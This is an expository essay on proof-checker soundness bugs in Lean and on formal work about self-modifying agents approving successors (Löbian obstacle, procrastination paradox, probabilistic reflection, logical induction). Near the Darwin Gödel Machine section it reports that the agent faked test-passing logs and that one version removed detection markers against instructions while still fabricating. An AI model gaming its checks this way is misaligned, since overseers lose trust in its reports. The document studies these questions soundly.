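| Overflow in a memory counter | Selsam, with internal models | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime unaffected | 21 August |

Kumar's proof became widely known because it appeared to refute the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture, which is unproved, is that you always reach 1 if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean's kernel failed to check some of the arguments in definitions of nested inductive types. An inductive type is built up from basic constructions, as a tree is built from smaller trees, and it is nested if, for example, each tree contains a list of trees. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes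 in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar published the proof on 25 July. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False three days later, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after that report.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts that the false refutation also passed nanoda, and adds that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. Nanoda did not have the Lean bug, but Kumar's proof also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda. Independent checkers protect well against accidents because two programs rarely make the same mistake on the same input, but someone searching for weaknesses can exploit a different bug in each.

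A small error in the proposition test made it possible to derive a contradiction. Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as equal, so it must not let anyone extract data from a proof. Otherwise one could build two proofs of the same proposition, extract 0 from one and 1 from the other, and conclude that 0 = 1. For certain malformed expressions, the test returned "not a proposition" instead of reporting an error, and the kernel then skipped this safeguard.

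The equality bug would have been harder to catch by verifying one function at a time. The underlying test confirmed only true equalities but missed some, so it could confirm a = b and b = c but not a = c. The kernel stored confirmed equalities in groups, so once it had confirmed the first two, it also accepted the third. Since a = c was true, the test with this storage would apparently still have met the specification of accepting only true equalities. But a crafted inductive definition used the change in results to make a type not match its own computation rule, which led to the contradiction. Ruling this out requires a proof about the whole kernel, or at least about how the equality test and the code for inductive types work together.

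The Lean developers stress in the release notes for version 4.34.0 (2026) that the three faults Selsam reported need deliberately constructed input. The faults matter for proofs from untrusted sources, not for a project that checks only its own code. But language models now write machine-checked proofs, and Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes letting a proof checker decide which changes a program may make to itself. In both cases the kernel receives proofs from a system that may gain from getting an invalid proof accepted. The developers recommend adding an external checker such as nanoda, because some of the faults persist even when a proof is exported and checked separately.

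### An audit of Lean4Lean

Suppose someone describes Lean4Lean as a verified checker. These questions bring out how much the description covers.

1. Which program did they verify? Lean4Lean is a separate checker, while most Lean users rely on the C++ kernel. Carneiro kept the two programs close in structure, and most of the oddities he found in one were also in the other. A proof about Lean4Lean is therefore good evidence about the C++ kernel, but it does not cover it.

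2. What would the theorem establish about an accepted proof? It would establish that the proof is well typed according to Lean's rules. This is the implementation claim, and it leaves open whether the rules are consistent.

3. How much of the code does the proof cover? It covers some representative functions. Lean4Lean accepts inductive types in practice, but Carneiro's formal theory does not yet specify what a valid inductive definition may add, which he calls "a known gap". Kumar's false refutation exploited inductive types, and so did the exploits of the equality test, so the unverified part includes the area where attacks on the official kernel succeeded.

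4. Does the verification depend on unproved mathematics? In 2024 Carneiro found an error in his own earlier proof of unique typing, the property that any two types of an expression are equal. He downgraded the theorem to a conjecture and wrote that the checker's correctness needs some form of it. The earlier consistency proof survives because it has a route that avoids unique typing.

5. What is known about consistency? Carneiro proved an earlier version of Lean consistent, assuming standard set theory and, for each n, the existence of n inaccessible cardinals. The proof does not carry over directly to Lean 4, which has new kinds of inductive types and equalities. According to the abstract of *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), a talk given in January, nobody had yet formalised a soundness proof for Lean's theory. Any such proof in Lean would need an extra assumption, as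 Harrison's did.

6. What checked the verification? Lean did, so a bug in its kernel could have let a faulty proof through. Rechecking with nanoda reduces this risk, except for bugs that both programs share, such as the faulty proposition test.

7. What does the program run on? It uses Lean's compiler and runtime. The developers exempted only checkers that do not use this runtime from the memory-counter bug, so Lean4Lean falls outside that exemption. A proof about its source code would not have revealed the problem.

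8. How has it done in tests? It has checked all of Mathlib, and Lean's Kernel Arena, a public test site for checkers, lists its verdict on each test file. Carneiro warns that testing is a weak defence here, because soundness bugs tend to occur where the developer never thought of the error.

On these answers, "verified checker" claims too much. "An independent checker, partly verified against Lean's typing rules" would be accurate.

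## Getting an agent to approve its successor

Milawa can switch to a more capable proof checker because it has a proof that everything the new checker accepts has a core proof. An AI system that replaces itself needs a stronger guarantee, because its replacement will act in the world and those actions have to serve the original system's goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). "Tiling" means that an agent's properties persist from version to version. According to *Seeking Collaborators*, a later project description, a set of properties tiles if, when predecessor and successor both have them, no self-modification will change them.

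An agent can't predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, because an agent that could would already be as smart as the successor. MIRI's *New report* calls this the Vingean principle. The agent therefore has to reason about its successor in general terms, for instance from a rule in the successor's source code. MIRI thinks real agents are unlikely to act on formal proofs alone, but it uses proof as the best formal model of abstract reasoning currently available.

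### An agent that acts only on proof

Let G be the agent's goal, say that a certain reservoir never overflows. The agent A reasons in a theory T and may take an action a only if it finds a proof that the action meets the goal:

T ⊢ a → G

Here a stands for the sentence "A takes action a". One possible action is to build a successor, A′, and leave the reservoir to it. A′ follows the same rule with a theory T′. A also gives it a proof that one action, such as leaving the gates alone, is safe, so that A′ always has something it may do. Write □′ for provability in T′ and let b be any action open to A′. To approve A′, A has to prove the following in T:

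1. If A builds A′, then A′ takes some action b from a finite list. (the design of A′)
2. If A′ takes b, then □′(b → G). (the rule in its source code)
3. □′(b → G) → (b → G). (reflection for T′)
4. If A′ takes b, then G. (from lines 2 and 3)
5. If A builds A′, then G. (from line 1, and line 4 for every b)

Lines 1 and 2 concern a program that A can read. Only line 3 requires T to prove something about the reliability of T′. A can't check the successor's proofs instead, because it has to decide before A′ has found any.

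Suppose T′ is the same theory as T. By Löb's theorem, T proves line 3 for a given b only if it proves b → G. So A can approve A′ by this argument only if it can already prove every action on the list safe, in which case it doesn't need to trust the judgement of A′. A stronger T′ doesn't help. If T proved line 3 for every b on the list, T′ would too, so by Löb's theorem T′ would prove b → G for each of them, however dangerous. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

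Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, derive an absurd consequence from a version with expected utilities. Their agent has a fallback policy, which fixes a default action for every observation, and an untrusted component, the suggester, which proposes improvements. The agent follows a proposal only if the suggester supplies a valid proof that the proposed action has at least as much expected utility as the default. To approve a successor with the same design and the same theory T, the agent would need T to prove that whenever T proves "this action is at least as good as the default", the claim is true. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove the claim for every action, which would make the successor's fallback policy the worst of all possible policies.

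Alternating between two theories fails too. Suppose T proves Con(T′) and T′ proves Con(T). If T were inconsistent, T′ could prove that by checking the derivation of a contradiction in T. Since T′ also proves Con(T), T′ would then be inconsistent. This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves Con(T′) → Con(T), and therefore Con(T). By the second incompleteness theorem, T is inconsistent.

### Three generations

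The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let R₀ be PA, let R₁ be R₀ plus uniform reflection for R₀, and let R₂ be R₁ plus uniform reflection for R₁.

| Agent | Theory | Successors it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | R₂ | those that use R₁ or R₀ |
| A₂ | R₁ | those that use R₀ |
| A₃ | R₀ | only those that use a finite part of PA |

A₁ considers building A₂. A₁ can tell from A₂'s source code that A₂ will take an action b only if R₁ proves b → G. R₂ includes reflection for R₁, so A₁ concludes that b → G is true for whatever action b A₂ takes. A₁ doesn't need to know whether A₂ will open a gate or build another agent, since A₂ must justify building A₃ like any other action. A₂ later reasons the same way, one level down, and builds A₃. But A₃ cannot approve a copy of itself, because PA doesn't prove the reflection instances it would need.

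A₃ also has fewer actions open to it. Suppose an engineer proposes to install a program that searches for a PA-proof of 0 = 1 and floods the reservoir if it finds one. R₁ proves that PA is consistent, so A₁ and A₂ can prove the program harmless. A₃ can't, because proving this would amount to proving Con(PA) in PA. The program is contrived, but A₃ also can't take any other action whose safety proof depends on the consistency of PA.

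Fallenstein and Soares build their series from ZFC and let the agent start at T₇, which allows seven rewrites. To show that all these theories are consistent, they assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. An agent that starts with the union of all the finite stages could put off choosing the number of rewrites, but its first successor would still have to use some particular stage. Larger ordinals postpone the choice further, but the series always runs out because no sequence of ordinals descends forever. Fallenstein and Soares don't consider this a satisfactory solution.

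### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent for which it would be a disaster if a designer found some other way to let it trust its successor's proofs completely. The agent's goal is to press a button at some time, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same source code.

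The agent reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that it will press it later. It concludes that it will eventually press the button either way and can safely wait. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

This argument requires only that the agent trust its successor's reasoning enough to justify waiting. An agent that uses ZFC presses the button at once, because ZFC can't prove the reflection instance that would justify waiting. The Löbian obstacle therefore keeps such an agent from procrastinating, and a designer who removes the obstacle has to make sure the paradox doesn't return.

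*The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky's note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If every theory in an infinite sequence T₁, T₂, T₃, … extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only non-standard models. Even if they are consistent, they prove false statements about the ordinary numbers.

One can prove this with a row of agents, one for each theory, provided a program can list the theories. Let agent i press the button exactly when Tᵢ does not prove that some agent after i presses it. The diagonal lemma makes this circular definition legitimate. Now reason in Tᵢ:

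1. If agent i + 1 presses the button, then some agent after i presses it.
2. If agent i + 1 doesn't press it, then Tᵢ₊₁ proves that some agent after i + 1 does. Since Tᵢ₊₁ is sound, some agent after i + 1 does press it.
3. In both cases, some agent after i presses the button.

So every Tᵢ proves that a later agent presses the button. But by the definition no agent ever presses it, so every Tᵢ proves something false.

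A reader commenting on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* objects that the faulty reasoning has an inductive step but no base case, and that some agent would eventually press the button in a finite universe or if the succession of agents had a built-in countdown. The reader is right, and the series R₂, R₁, R₀ is such a countdown. But a countdown also limits the number of successors, so anyone who wants unlimited rewrites needs another safeguard against endless postponement.

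### Endless chains with limited trust

An endless chain of sound theories is possible if each theory proves reflection for the next only for Π₁ sentences, which claim that something never happens. Fallenstein and Soares cite this result as more promising than the countdown. The following construction gives such a chain, assuming that ZFC is consistent. Let C₀ be PA, and let Cₖ₊₁ be Cₖ plus Con(Cₖ). For each n, let Dₙ be PA with one more axiom:

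If m is the smallest number that codes a ZFC-proof of 0 = 1, then Cₘ₋ₙ is consistent.

There is no such m, so the axiom is true and every Dₙ is sound. Dₙ can also prove that all Π₁ theorems of Dₙ₊₁ are true, by considering two cases:

- Suppose ZFC is consistent. Then its Π₁ theorems are true. ZFC proves the axioms of Dₙ₊₁, because it proves that every Cₖ is consistent. So the Π₁ theorems of Dₙ₊₁ are true as well.
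- Suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and let m be the smallest code of a contradiction. Checking the numbers up to n shows that m is larger than n, so by the extra axiom Cₘ₋ₙ is consistent. Con(Cₘ₋ₙ₋₁) is one of the axioms of Cₘ₋ₙ, which therefore proves everything that Dₙ₊₁ proves. Since Cₘ₋ₙ is consistent, its Π₁ theorems are true.

An agent that uses D₀ can approve a successor that uses D₁, and so on without end. No successor's theory is weaker than PA. The goal "the reservoir never overflows" has the right form if a program can simulate the environment. Fallenstein and Soares show that a comparison of total expected rewards can also have this form if the rewards are computable and later ones count for less and less. The total reward remaining after any given time then has a computable upper limit, so the agent can state the whole comparison using finite sums.

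This chain doesn't justify procrastination, because "some later agent presses the button" is not a Π₁ sentence. A user who wants the button pressed can set a deadline. The goal then becomes "the deadline never passes with the button unpressed", which is Π₁, so the chain can handle it.

Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism keeps a single theory for all generations. Add to PA a symbol κ for an unspecified number and, for every formula φ, the axiom

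κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1))

where □ stands for provability in this enlarged theory. In words, whatever the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1. This is safe if PA is sound. When κ is 0, the new axioms hold automatically, so all the theorems are true. If the theorems are true when κ is k, then the axioms are true when κ is k + 1, and so are the theorems. By induction, every theorem is true whatever number κ stands for.

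Suppose the agent takes an action only if it can prove that the reservoir won't overflow in the next κ steps, and it is considering building an exact copy of itself, which takes one step. The copy will act only if it can prove that the reservoir is safe for κ steps from then on. From the existence of such a proof, the axiom lets the agent infer safety for κ − 1 steps. The agent can check the step spent building the copy directly, which brings the total to κ, so it may build the copy. The agent never proves that the reservoir is safe forever, but a reader outside the system can draw that conclusion because any number can be substituted for κ.

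The same rule prevents procrastination. If the goal is to press the button within κ steps, the proof also has to cover κ = 0, which requires pressing it immediately. But this rules out a good plan to press the button at the next step, so here too the user has to set a deadline.

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements both reflection and a version of this idea in HOL4. Assuming a large cardinal, it builds a model of HOL inside HOL. Whatever HOL proves is true in the model, and a program produces a proof that the statement has the same meaning inside the model as outside. HOL with the large-cardinal assumption can therefore prove "if φ is provable, then φ" for HOL without it, which is a single step down, like the step from A₂ to A₃. Assuming an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, the paper extends the method to "model polymorphism", in which the model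 can vary with a number that plays a role like κ's.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that the work ran into difficulties that were not obvious from the theory. The most important came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one statement cover objects of many types. The next goal was to develop toy models of agents within HOL, so Fallenstein and Kumar had built a reflection principle but not yet an agent that uses one.

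### Acting on what is assertible

In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, Weaver (2013) changes the rule for acting instead of the theory. Suppose a machine M may act only after it has proved A. M then can't act on an assistant's mere report that A is provable, or on knowing how to construct a proof of A that is too long to write out.

For both cases it would be enough to let M act on a proof of □A as well as on a proof of A. But M might prove "A or □A" without proving either part. It might also need ∀n A(n) but be able to prove only that each instance is provable, ∀n □A(n). Weaver shows that no consistent theory containing PA can always get from ∀n □A(n) to ∀n A(n). For example, let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". Any such theory can prove ∀n □A(n) by Heck's two cases, but ∀n A(n) is its consistency statement, which it cannot prove.

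M also can't ignore the □ signs. PA proves □Con(PA) → □(0 = 1), which says that if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0 = 1. Without the □ signs, this would become Con(PA) → 0 = 1, which is false.

Weaver adds a predicate for "A is assertible", written here as ■A, which means that A has a perfect rational justification. The axioms include A → ■A but not ■A → A, and they allow one to infer ■∀n A(n) from ∀n ■A(n). Sentences containing ■ obey intuitionistic logic, because with excluded middle one could prove ■(0 = 1). A final axiom makes all the other axioms assertible. The system then proves, by induction on the lines of a proof, that all its theorems are assertible. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible.

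Weaver's "box rule" then lets M act on ■A whenever it may act on A. This covers all the cases above. For example, "A or □A" implies "■A or ■A", which is just ■A.

Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the system never infers A from ■A. The designer in effect makes that inference by adopting the box rule, and must justify it from outside the system. Weaver proves that if the original theory is sound, the enlarged system never proves ■A, ■■A or any version with more boxes, for a false arithmetical sentence A. Consistency of the original theory is not enough. If that theory is N, the consistent theory that proves PA inconsistent, the enlarged system proves ■(0 = 1), and the box rule would permit whatever a proof of 0 = 1 permits.

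Letting another agent act is harder, because M has to approve all its future judgements at once. One option Weaver gives is to let the second agent prove theorems but not act on them. For agents that do act, Weaver introduces symbols κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, where each κᵢ equals κᵢ₊₁ + 1. Agent i may take an action if it proves that the action leads to G preceded by κᵢ copies of ■. Since agent 2 acts only on a proof, agent 1 can derive agent 2's conclusion with one more ■ in front. This makes κ₂ + 1 = κ₁ copies, the number agent 1 needs to activate agent 2.

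All the agents use the same theory, but the κᵢ decrease from each agent to the next. Standard natural numbers can't decrease forever, so the κᵢ have to be non-standard. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified very large number, and doubts that the problem as it stands has any standard solution.

The construction appears open to the procrastination paradox. Agent 1 has to know that agent 2 will act, but not what it will do. If every agent only activates the next one, each has the proof it needs, but none ever achieves G. Weaver's safety theorem doesn't exclude this, because it covers only finite stacks of ■ signs.

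### Giving up introspection

Ahrenbach's two "Löb-safe" logics drop positive introspection, the principle that an agent that knows something knows that it knows it, and likewise for belief. Standard logics of knowledge and belief assume or imply this principle. It corresponds to the derivability condition D3, which the usual proof of Löb's theorem needs, so that proof fails in Ahrenbach's logics. Both logics require an agent's beliefs to be consistent, and in the stronger one an agent never believes something while also believing that it doesn't know it.

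An agent that acts on formal proofs can't make this change, because D3 holds for PA and the other theories such an agent would use. The knowledge part of Ahrenbach's logics also leads to a contradiction that doesn't depend on D3. The contradiction uses a sentence λ that is provably equivalent to ¬Kλ, where Kλ means "the agent knows λ".

1. Kλ → λ (only truths can be known)
2. λ → ¬Kλ (the choice of λ)
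3. ¬Kλ (from lines 1 and 2)
4. λ (from line 3 and the choice of λ)
5. Kλ (from line 4, since the agent knows every theorem)

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. This is a form of the knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. Both of Ahrenbach's logics contain the principles in lines 1 and 5, and he insists that a realistic agent can reason about sentences like λ. The logics are consistent only if they exclude such sentences.

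The argument doesn't apply to belief, because beliefs can be false. For the same reason, an agent can't infer that something is true from knowing that its successor believes it, so the belief part of the logic gives the agent no grounds for approving the successor.

### Relying on a logic without proving it sound

Mathematicians rely on PA without a proof in PA that PA is sound, and it seems an agent could do the same. The agent might prove "if T is sound, then my successor's actions are safe", assume that T is sound, and build the successor.

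This works once. But an agent that acts on such conditional proofs acts on what T proves when T is assumed to be sound, so in effect it uses a stronger theory, T⁺. A successor with the same rule also uses T⁺. To approve it, the agent needs the soundness of T⁺, and T cannot prove this from the assumption that T is sound. Adding the soundness of T⁺ as a further assumption produces another theory, T⁺⁺, which has the same problem. As Weaver points out, Löb's theorem rules out any consistent extension that lets an agent infer A in general from the provability of A in that same extension.

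The designers could instead drop the demand for a safety proof and let the agent build any successor that contains the same proof checker, the same theory T and the same rule for building further successors. The agent can confirm this by reading the successor's code, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. The designers have to justify the arrangement by their own belief that T is sound, and no agent in the chain can replace T, even with a better theory.

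Some researchers would accept that restriction. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* would be more excited about work that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm and lets the AI beneath that level become very powerful. Others, including Abram Demski in work on tiling, try to replace proof with probability.

### Approving changes by a fixed test

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003. It has axioms that describe its hardware, environment, utility function and code, and one part of it, the proof searcher, uses them to look for proofs. The machine rewrites itself only when it has proved that switching to the new code now has higher expected utility than continuing to search for something better. If the axioms are true, so is this conclusion, and the switch is the right decision. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher.

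Fallenstein and Soares note that their own design becomes essentially a Gödel machine if the fallback policy is to keep acting on proofs in later steps. It is then very hard for the suggester to prove that a change is worthwhile, because it has to compare a future with the old code to one with the new, and both depend on proofs that nobody has found yet. If the new code is only a faster version of an old routine, comparing the two programs directly may be enough. If the change affects later decisions, the machine has to prove that the new version's proofs lead to good actions, and this is where the Löbian obstacle arises.

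The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code but uses a test score in place of a proof. Zhang, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) designed it this way because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. Their system is a coding agent built around a language model that stays fixed. The agent edits its own code, such as its tools for viewing and changing files, and the system then runs each new version on programming tasks. The system keeps working versions in an archive and picks parents for further changes from it. A version with a mediocre score can stay in the archive and may later lead to a good one.

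Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. The full system did better than versions that lacked either self-modification or the archive.

No theorem about provability restricts this method, because the system proves nothing about its successors. The scores are evidence about performance on those tasks, and they are only as reliable as the measurement. In some runs the agent faked a log showing that it had run its tests and passed them. The researchers then tried to have the system reduce such fabrication, which they detected using special markers in the logs. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions, while still fabricating results. The scoring rule was fixed, but it depended on logs from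 code that the agent could edit.

Amin returns to requiring a proof, but of a much smaller theorem than Schmidhuber requires. The design has a system that can change, a proposer that suggests changes, and a gate that decides whether to admit them. The proposer can be a person, a search program or a language model, and nobody has to trust it, because every proposal must come with evidence that the gate can check.

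The system in Amin's main example is a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. Each level runs the one below it. The rule for applying a function to its arguments is stored as ordinary data, so a program can overwrite the rule in the level above. The gate accepts a new rule only with a Lean proof that the rule is a conservative extension, which means roughly that programs that already worked still give the same results.

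Amin reports one change that the gate accepts and one that it rejects. The tower's notation puts the function first, so (+ 1 2) evaluates to 3. The accepted change allows a number in the function's place and multiplies it by the arguments, so (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. The rejected change is a wrapper that doubles every numerical result. It would make (+ 1 2) evaluate to 6, so no proof of conservative extension exists, and the kernel rejects the proposal before it can affect the running system.

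This avoids the Löbian obstacle because the kernel checks a particular proof about a particular change, so nobody has to show in advance that all future proposals will be good. The separate proofs still give a lasting guarantee, because if each change preserves the results of the version before it, any series of changes preserves the results of the original. But the guarantee covers only what the policy mentions, so a conservative change can still be useless, or harmful in cases where the old interpreter would have stopped with an error.

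The gate's policy can also change if the gate one level up approves. Amin's open questions include the proof theory of repeated reflection and which systems and gates are incompatible in principle. Milawa's switch to a new checker suggests how far such a change could go. One could prove in Lean that every change a new gate admits also has a proof the old gate would accept, but proving that everything Lean accepts is true would require a stronger theory.

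## Replacing proof of one's own soundness with probability

An agent that can't prove its successor's reasoning sound might still be confident in it. If it acts on high probability instead of proof, it needs a different reflection principle, such as "if I give P a probability of at least 90 per cent, then P". Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for principles of this kind. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes that Armstrong did not show that any agent would leave its successor unchanged.

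### Where Löb's proof breaks

Let pr⌜A⌝ be a term in the language of a system T that stands for the probability T gives to A. Suppose T proves

pr⌜P⌝ ≥ 0.9 → P

Löb's self-referential sentence becomes

L ↔ (pr⌜L⌝ ≥ 0.95 → P)

The derivability conditions need counterparts too. For D1, if T proves A, it also proves that A's probability is as close to 1 as we like. For D2, errors add up, so if A → B has a probability of at least 0.98 and A has a probability of at least 0.97, then B has a probability of at least 0.95. For D3, if A has a probability of at least q, then for any positive ε, T assigns a probability close to 1 to the statement that A's probability is at least q − ε.

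Now suppose that pr⌜L⌝ ≥ 0.951. By D3, T is almost certain that pr⌜L⌝ ≥ 0.95. This statement and L together imply P, so P has a probability of about 0.95 or more, and the hypothesis then gives P. T can carry out this argument, so it proves

pr⌜L⌝ ≥ 0.951 → P

To derive L, T would need the same implication with 0.95 in place of 0.951. The argument doesn't cover probabilities between the two, and a smaller ε narrows that gap without closing it. In Löb's original proof, D3 has no ε, so T derives exactly the implication L requires.

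Löb's theorem fails, as does its proof, when a probability of at least 0.9 replaces provability. Suppose T proves that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, and that 0 ≠ 1 has a probability above 0.9. Then T proves that 0 = 1 has a probability below 0.1. This contradicts the premise of "if 0 = 1 has a probability of at least 0.9, then 0 = 1", so T proves that implication without proving 0 = 1.

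The second incompleteness theorem still applies to T. If T also proved "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1 has probability 1", it would prove Con(T), the statement that T does not prove 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore can't prove this implication, even if everything it proves does get probability 1.

### A probability assignment that describes itself

Armstrong's argument assumes that a system can reason about its own probabilities without contradiction. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed in 2013 that suitable probabilities exist. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, because a language that can't contain its own truth predicate can still contain its own probability function.

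Let Pr(A) be the number actually assigned to A, as opposed to the term pr⌜A⌝ inside the language. An assignment is coherent if there is some way of weighting the models of T such that Pr(A) is the total weight of the models where A is true. Theorems of T then get probability 1 and contradictions get 0. The reflection scheme, as *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* presents it, covers every sentence A, including sentences about probabilities, and all fractions a and b:

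If a < Pr(A) < b, then Pr(a < pr⌜A⌝ < b) = 1.

If Pr(A) is 0.42, for instance, the assignment gives probability 1 to the statement that A's probability lies between 0.41 and 0.43, and also to the statement that it lies between 0.4199 and 0.4201.

The inequalities have to be strict. With ≤ in place of <, one could set both a and b to a sentence's exact probability, say 0.42, and the assignment would have to give probability 1 to the statement that the sentence has that probability. This leads to a contradiction for a sentence G that is equivalent to "the probability of G is below 0.3". If Pr(G) were exactly 0.3, the assignment would give probability 1 to that fact and therefore probability 0 to G. Any other value fails in a similar way.

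Under the strict scheme, G can only have probability 0.3. The assignment gives probability 1 to the claim that pr⌜G⌝ lies between 0.299 and 0.301. It gives probability 0.3 to the claim that pr⌜G⌝ lies below 0.3, because that claim is equivalent to G.

To prove that an assignment of this kind exists, one looks for a fixed point:

1. Take all coherent assignments for the extended language. Each is a point in a space with one coordinate between 0 and 1 for every sentence. The set is compact and convex, which means in particular that a weighted average of two such assignments is another.
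2. For any assignment Pr, collect all the true statements of the form a < pr⌜A⌝ < b about it. Let f(Pr) be the set of coherent assignments that are certain of all these statements. It is never empty, because one can take a model of T and interpret pr as Pr.
3. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then implies that some Pr belongs to its own f(Pr). This Pr is certain of the true statements about itself, so it satisfies the scheme.

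Kakutani's theorem requires f to have a closed graph, meaning that the relation between inputs and outputs is preserved under limits. The strict inequalities ensure this, because if Pr(A) lies strictly between a and b, so does the probability of A under any assignment close enough to Pr.

The proof gives no method for finding the fixed point, and no program can compute a coherent assignment that gives PA's axioms probability 1, even if it only has to approximate each value to any requested precision. With such a program, we could go through the sentences of arithmetic one by one and add either the sentence or its negation to PA, always choosing one with probability above one third given the earlier choices. The result would be a consistent and complete theory whose axioms a program can list, which the first incompleteness theorem rules out.

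The assignment also gives wrong probabilities to some claims about infinitely many numbers. It gives probability 0.3 to pr⌜G⌝ being below 0.3, and hence to the gap being more than 1/n for some whole number n. Yet for each particular n, it gives probability 1 to the gap being smaller than 1/n. Similarly, the theory N proves that some number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA, but refutes this for each particular number. *reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that any coherent assignment satisfying the scheme puts all its weight on non-standard models. An agent relying on such probabilities could be confident that some later agent presses the button while being certain, of each particular agent, that it doesn't.

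The assignment also cannot give probability 1 to the statement that it is coherent and satisfies the scheme. Let G′ be a sentence equivalent to "the probability of G′ is below 1". If Pr(G′) were below 1, the scheme would give that fact probability 1, and G′ would then have probability 1 too, a contradiction. So Pr(G′) is 1, and the equivalent statement that pr⌜G′⌝ is below 1 also has probability 1. If the assignment also gave probability 1 to its own coherence and to the scheme, then by the same argument it would give probability 1 to the statement that pr⌜G′⌝ is 1. A coherent assignment cannot give probability 1 to both statements.

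Some of the researchers had hoped that a probability assignment could start with a small probability for its own reflection principle and gain self-trust by repeatedly conditioning on it. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that the starting probability would have to be zero, so this can't work. A weaker principle might still be possible.

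### Logical induction

No program can compute a coherent assignment for PA, but a program can keep revising its probabilities so that they become coherent in the limit. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) construct such a program by treating probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence A pays $1 if A is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents corresponds to a probability of 60 per cent. Each day a slow proof search proves more theorems, and the market sets new prices.

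The traders in this market are programs that choose their trades in polynomial time. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without limit, judged by all the outcomes that the theorems found so far leave open. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit. The algorithm produces one as follows:

1. It lists all the traders and lets more of them take part as time goes on.
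2. It gives each trader a fixed budget for losses, and scales the trades so that the budgets have a finite total.
3. It combines all the trades for the day into a single order.
4. It searches for prices at which this order can gain almost nothing, whatever the truth about the sentences turns out to be.

Suitable prices exist because the traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices. Only finitely many sentences are for sale on any day, so a search through fractions finds prices that are close enough. If the traders' combined order can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, its total gain never exceeds one dollar, and no trader contributing to it can make unlimited profits.

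The continuity requirement also handles self-referential sentences like G, such as "today's price for this sentence is below 30 cents". A trader could profit by buying if the price were clearly lower and selling if it were clearly higher, so the price of such sentences converges to 30 cents over the days. No trader can exploit the sentence's switch from true to false at exactly 30 cents, because a trader's orders must change continuously with the price.

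### Belief in finitistic consistency

Recall that Con_T(k) is the statement that no T-proof of at most k symbols ends in a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if T is consistent, then for any computable function f,

Prₙ(Con_T(f(n))) → 1 as n grows,

where Prₙ is the price on day n of a market that learns from T's theorems.

For example, let f(n) be 10ⁿ. On day 100 the statement covers all proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, far too many for anyone to check. Consider a trader that buys one share whenever the price is at most 90 cents, then waits until the proof search has verified that statement before buying again. It risks at most 90 cents at a time and gains at least 10 cents on each share. If the price were 90 cents or less on infinitely many days, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so from some day on the price must stay above 90 cents. The same argument works for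 any price below a dollar.

The same argument works for the consistency of a stronger theory. If ZFC is consistent, a market that learns from PA comes to assign high probability to the statement that no ZFC-proof of up to f(n) symbols derives a contradiction, because PA can prove each such statement by calculation.

A logical inductor eventually becomes almost certain of each bounded consistency statement by the time it reaches that statement, but the probability it assigns to Con(T), which covers them all, does not converge to 1. Even in the limit, it never becomes certain of a sentence that T does not prove.

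The theorem also assumes that T is consistent. If T contains a contradiction that the proof search would reach only on day one million, the probability assigned to T's consistency could be 99% until then. High confidence on day 1,000 therefore gives a reader who doubts T little reason to trust it.

### Trust in later beliefs

The self-trust theorem comes closer to what an agent needs to approve a successor. Let A₁, A₂, A₃, … be sentences that a program can write out quickly, let f(n) be a day after day n, and let p be a probability. Roughly, the theorem states that

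Prₙ(Aₙ is true and its price on day f(n) is above p) ≳ p × Prₙ(its price on day f(n) is above p)

where ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks to zero as n grows. In other words, if the inductor learned only that its later price for Aₙ would be above 90 per cent, it would now give Aₙ a probability of at least about 90 per cent.

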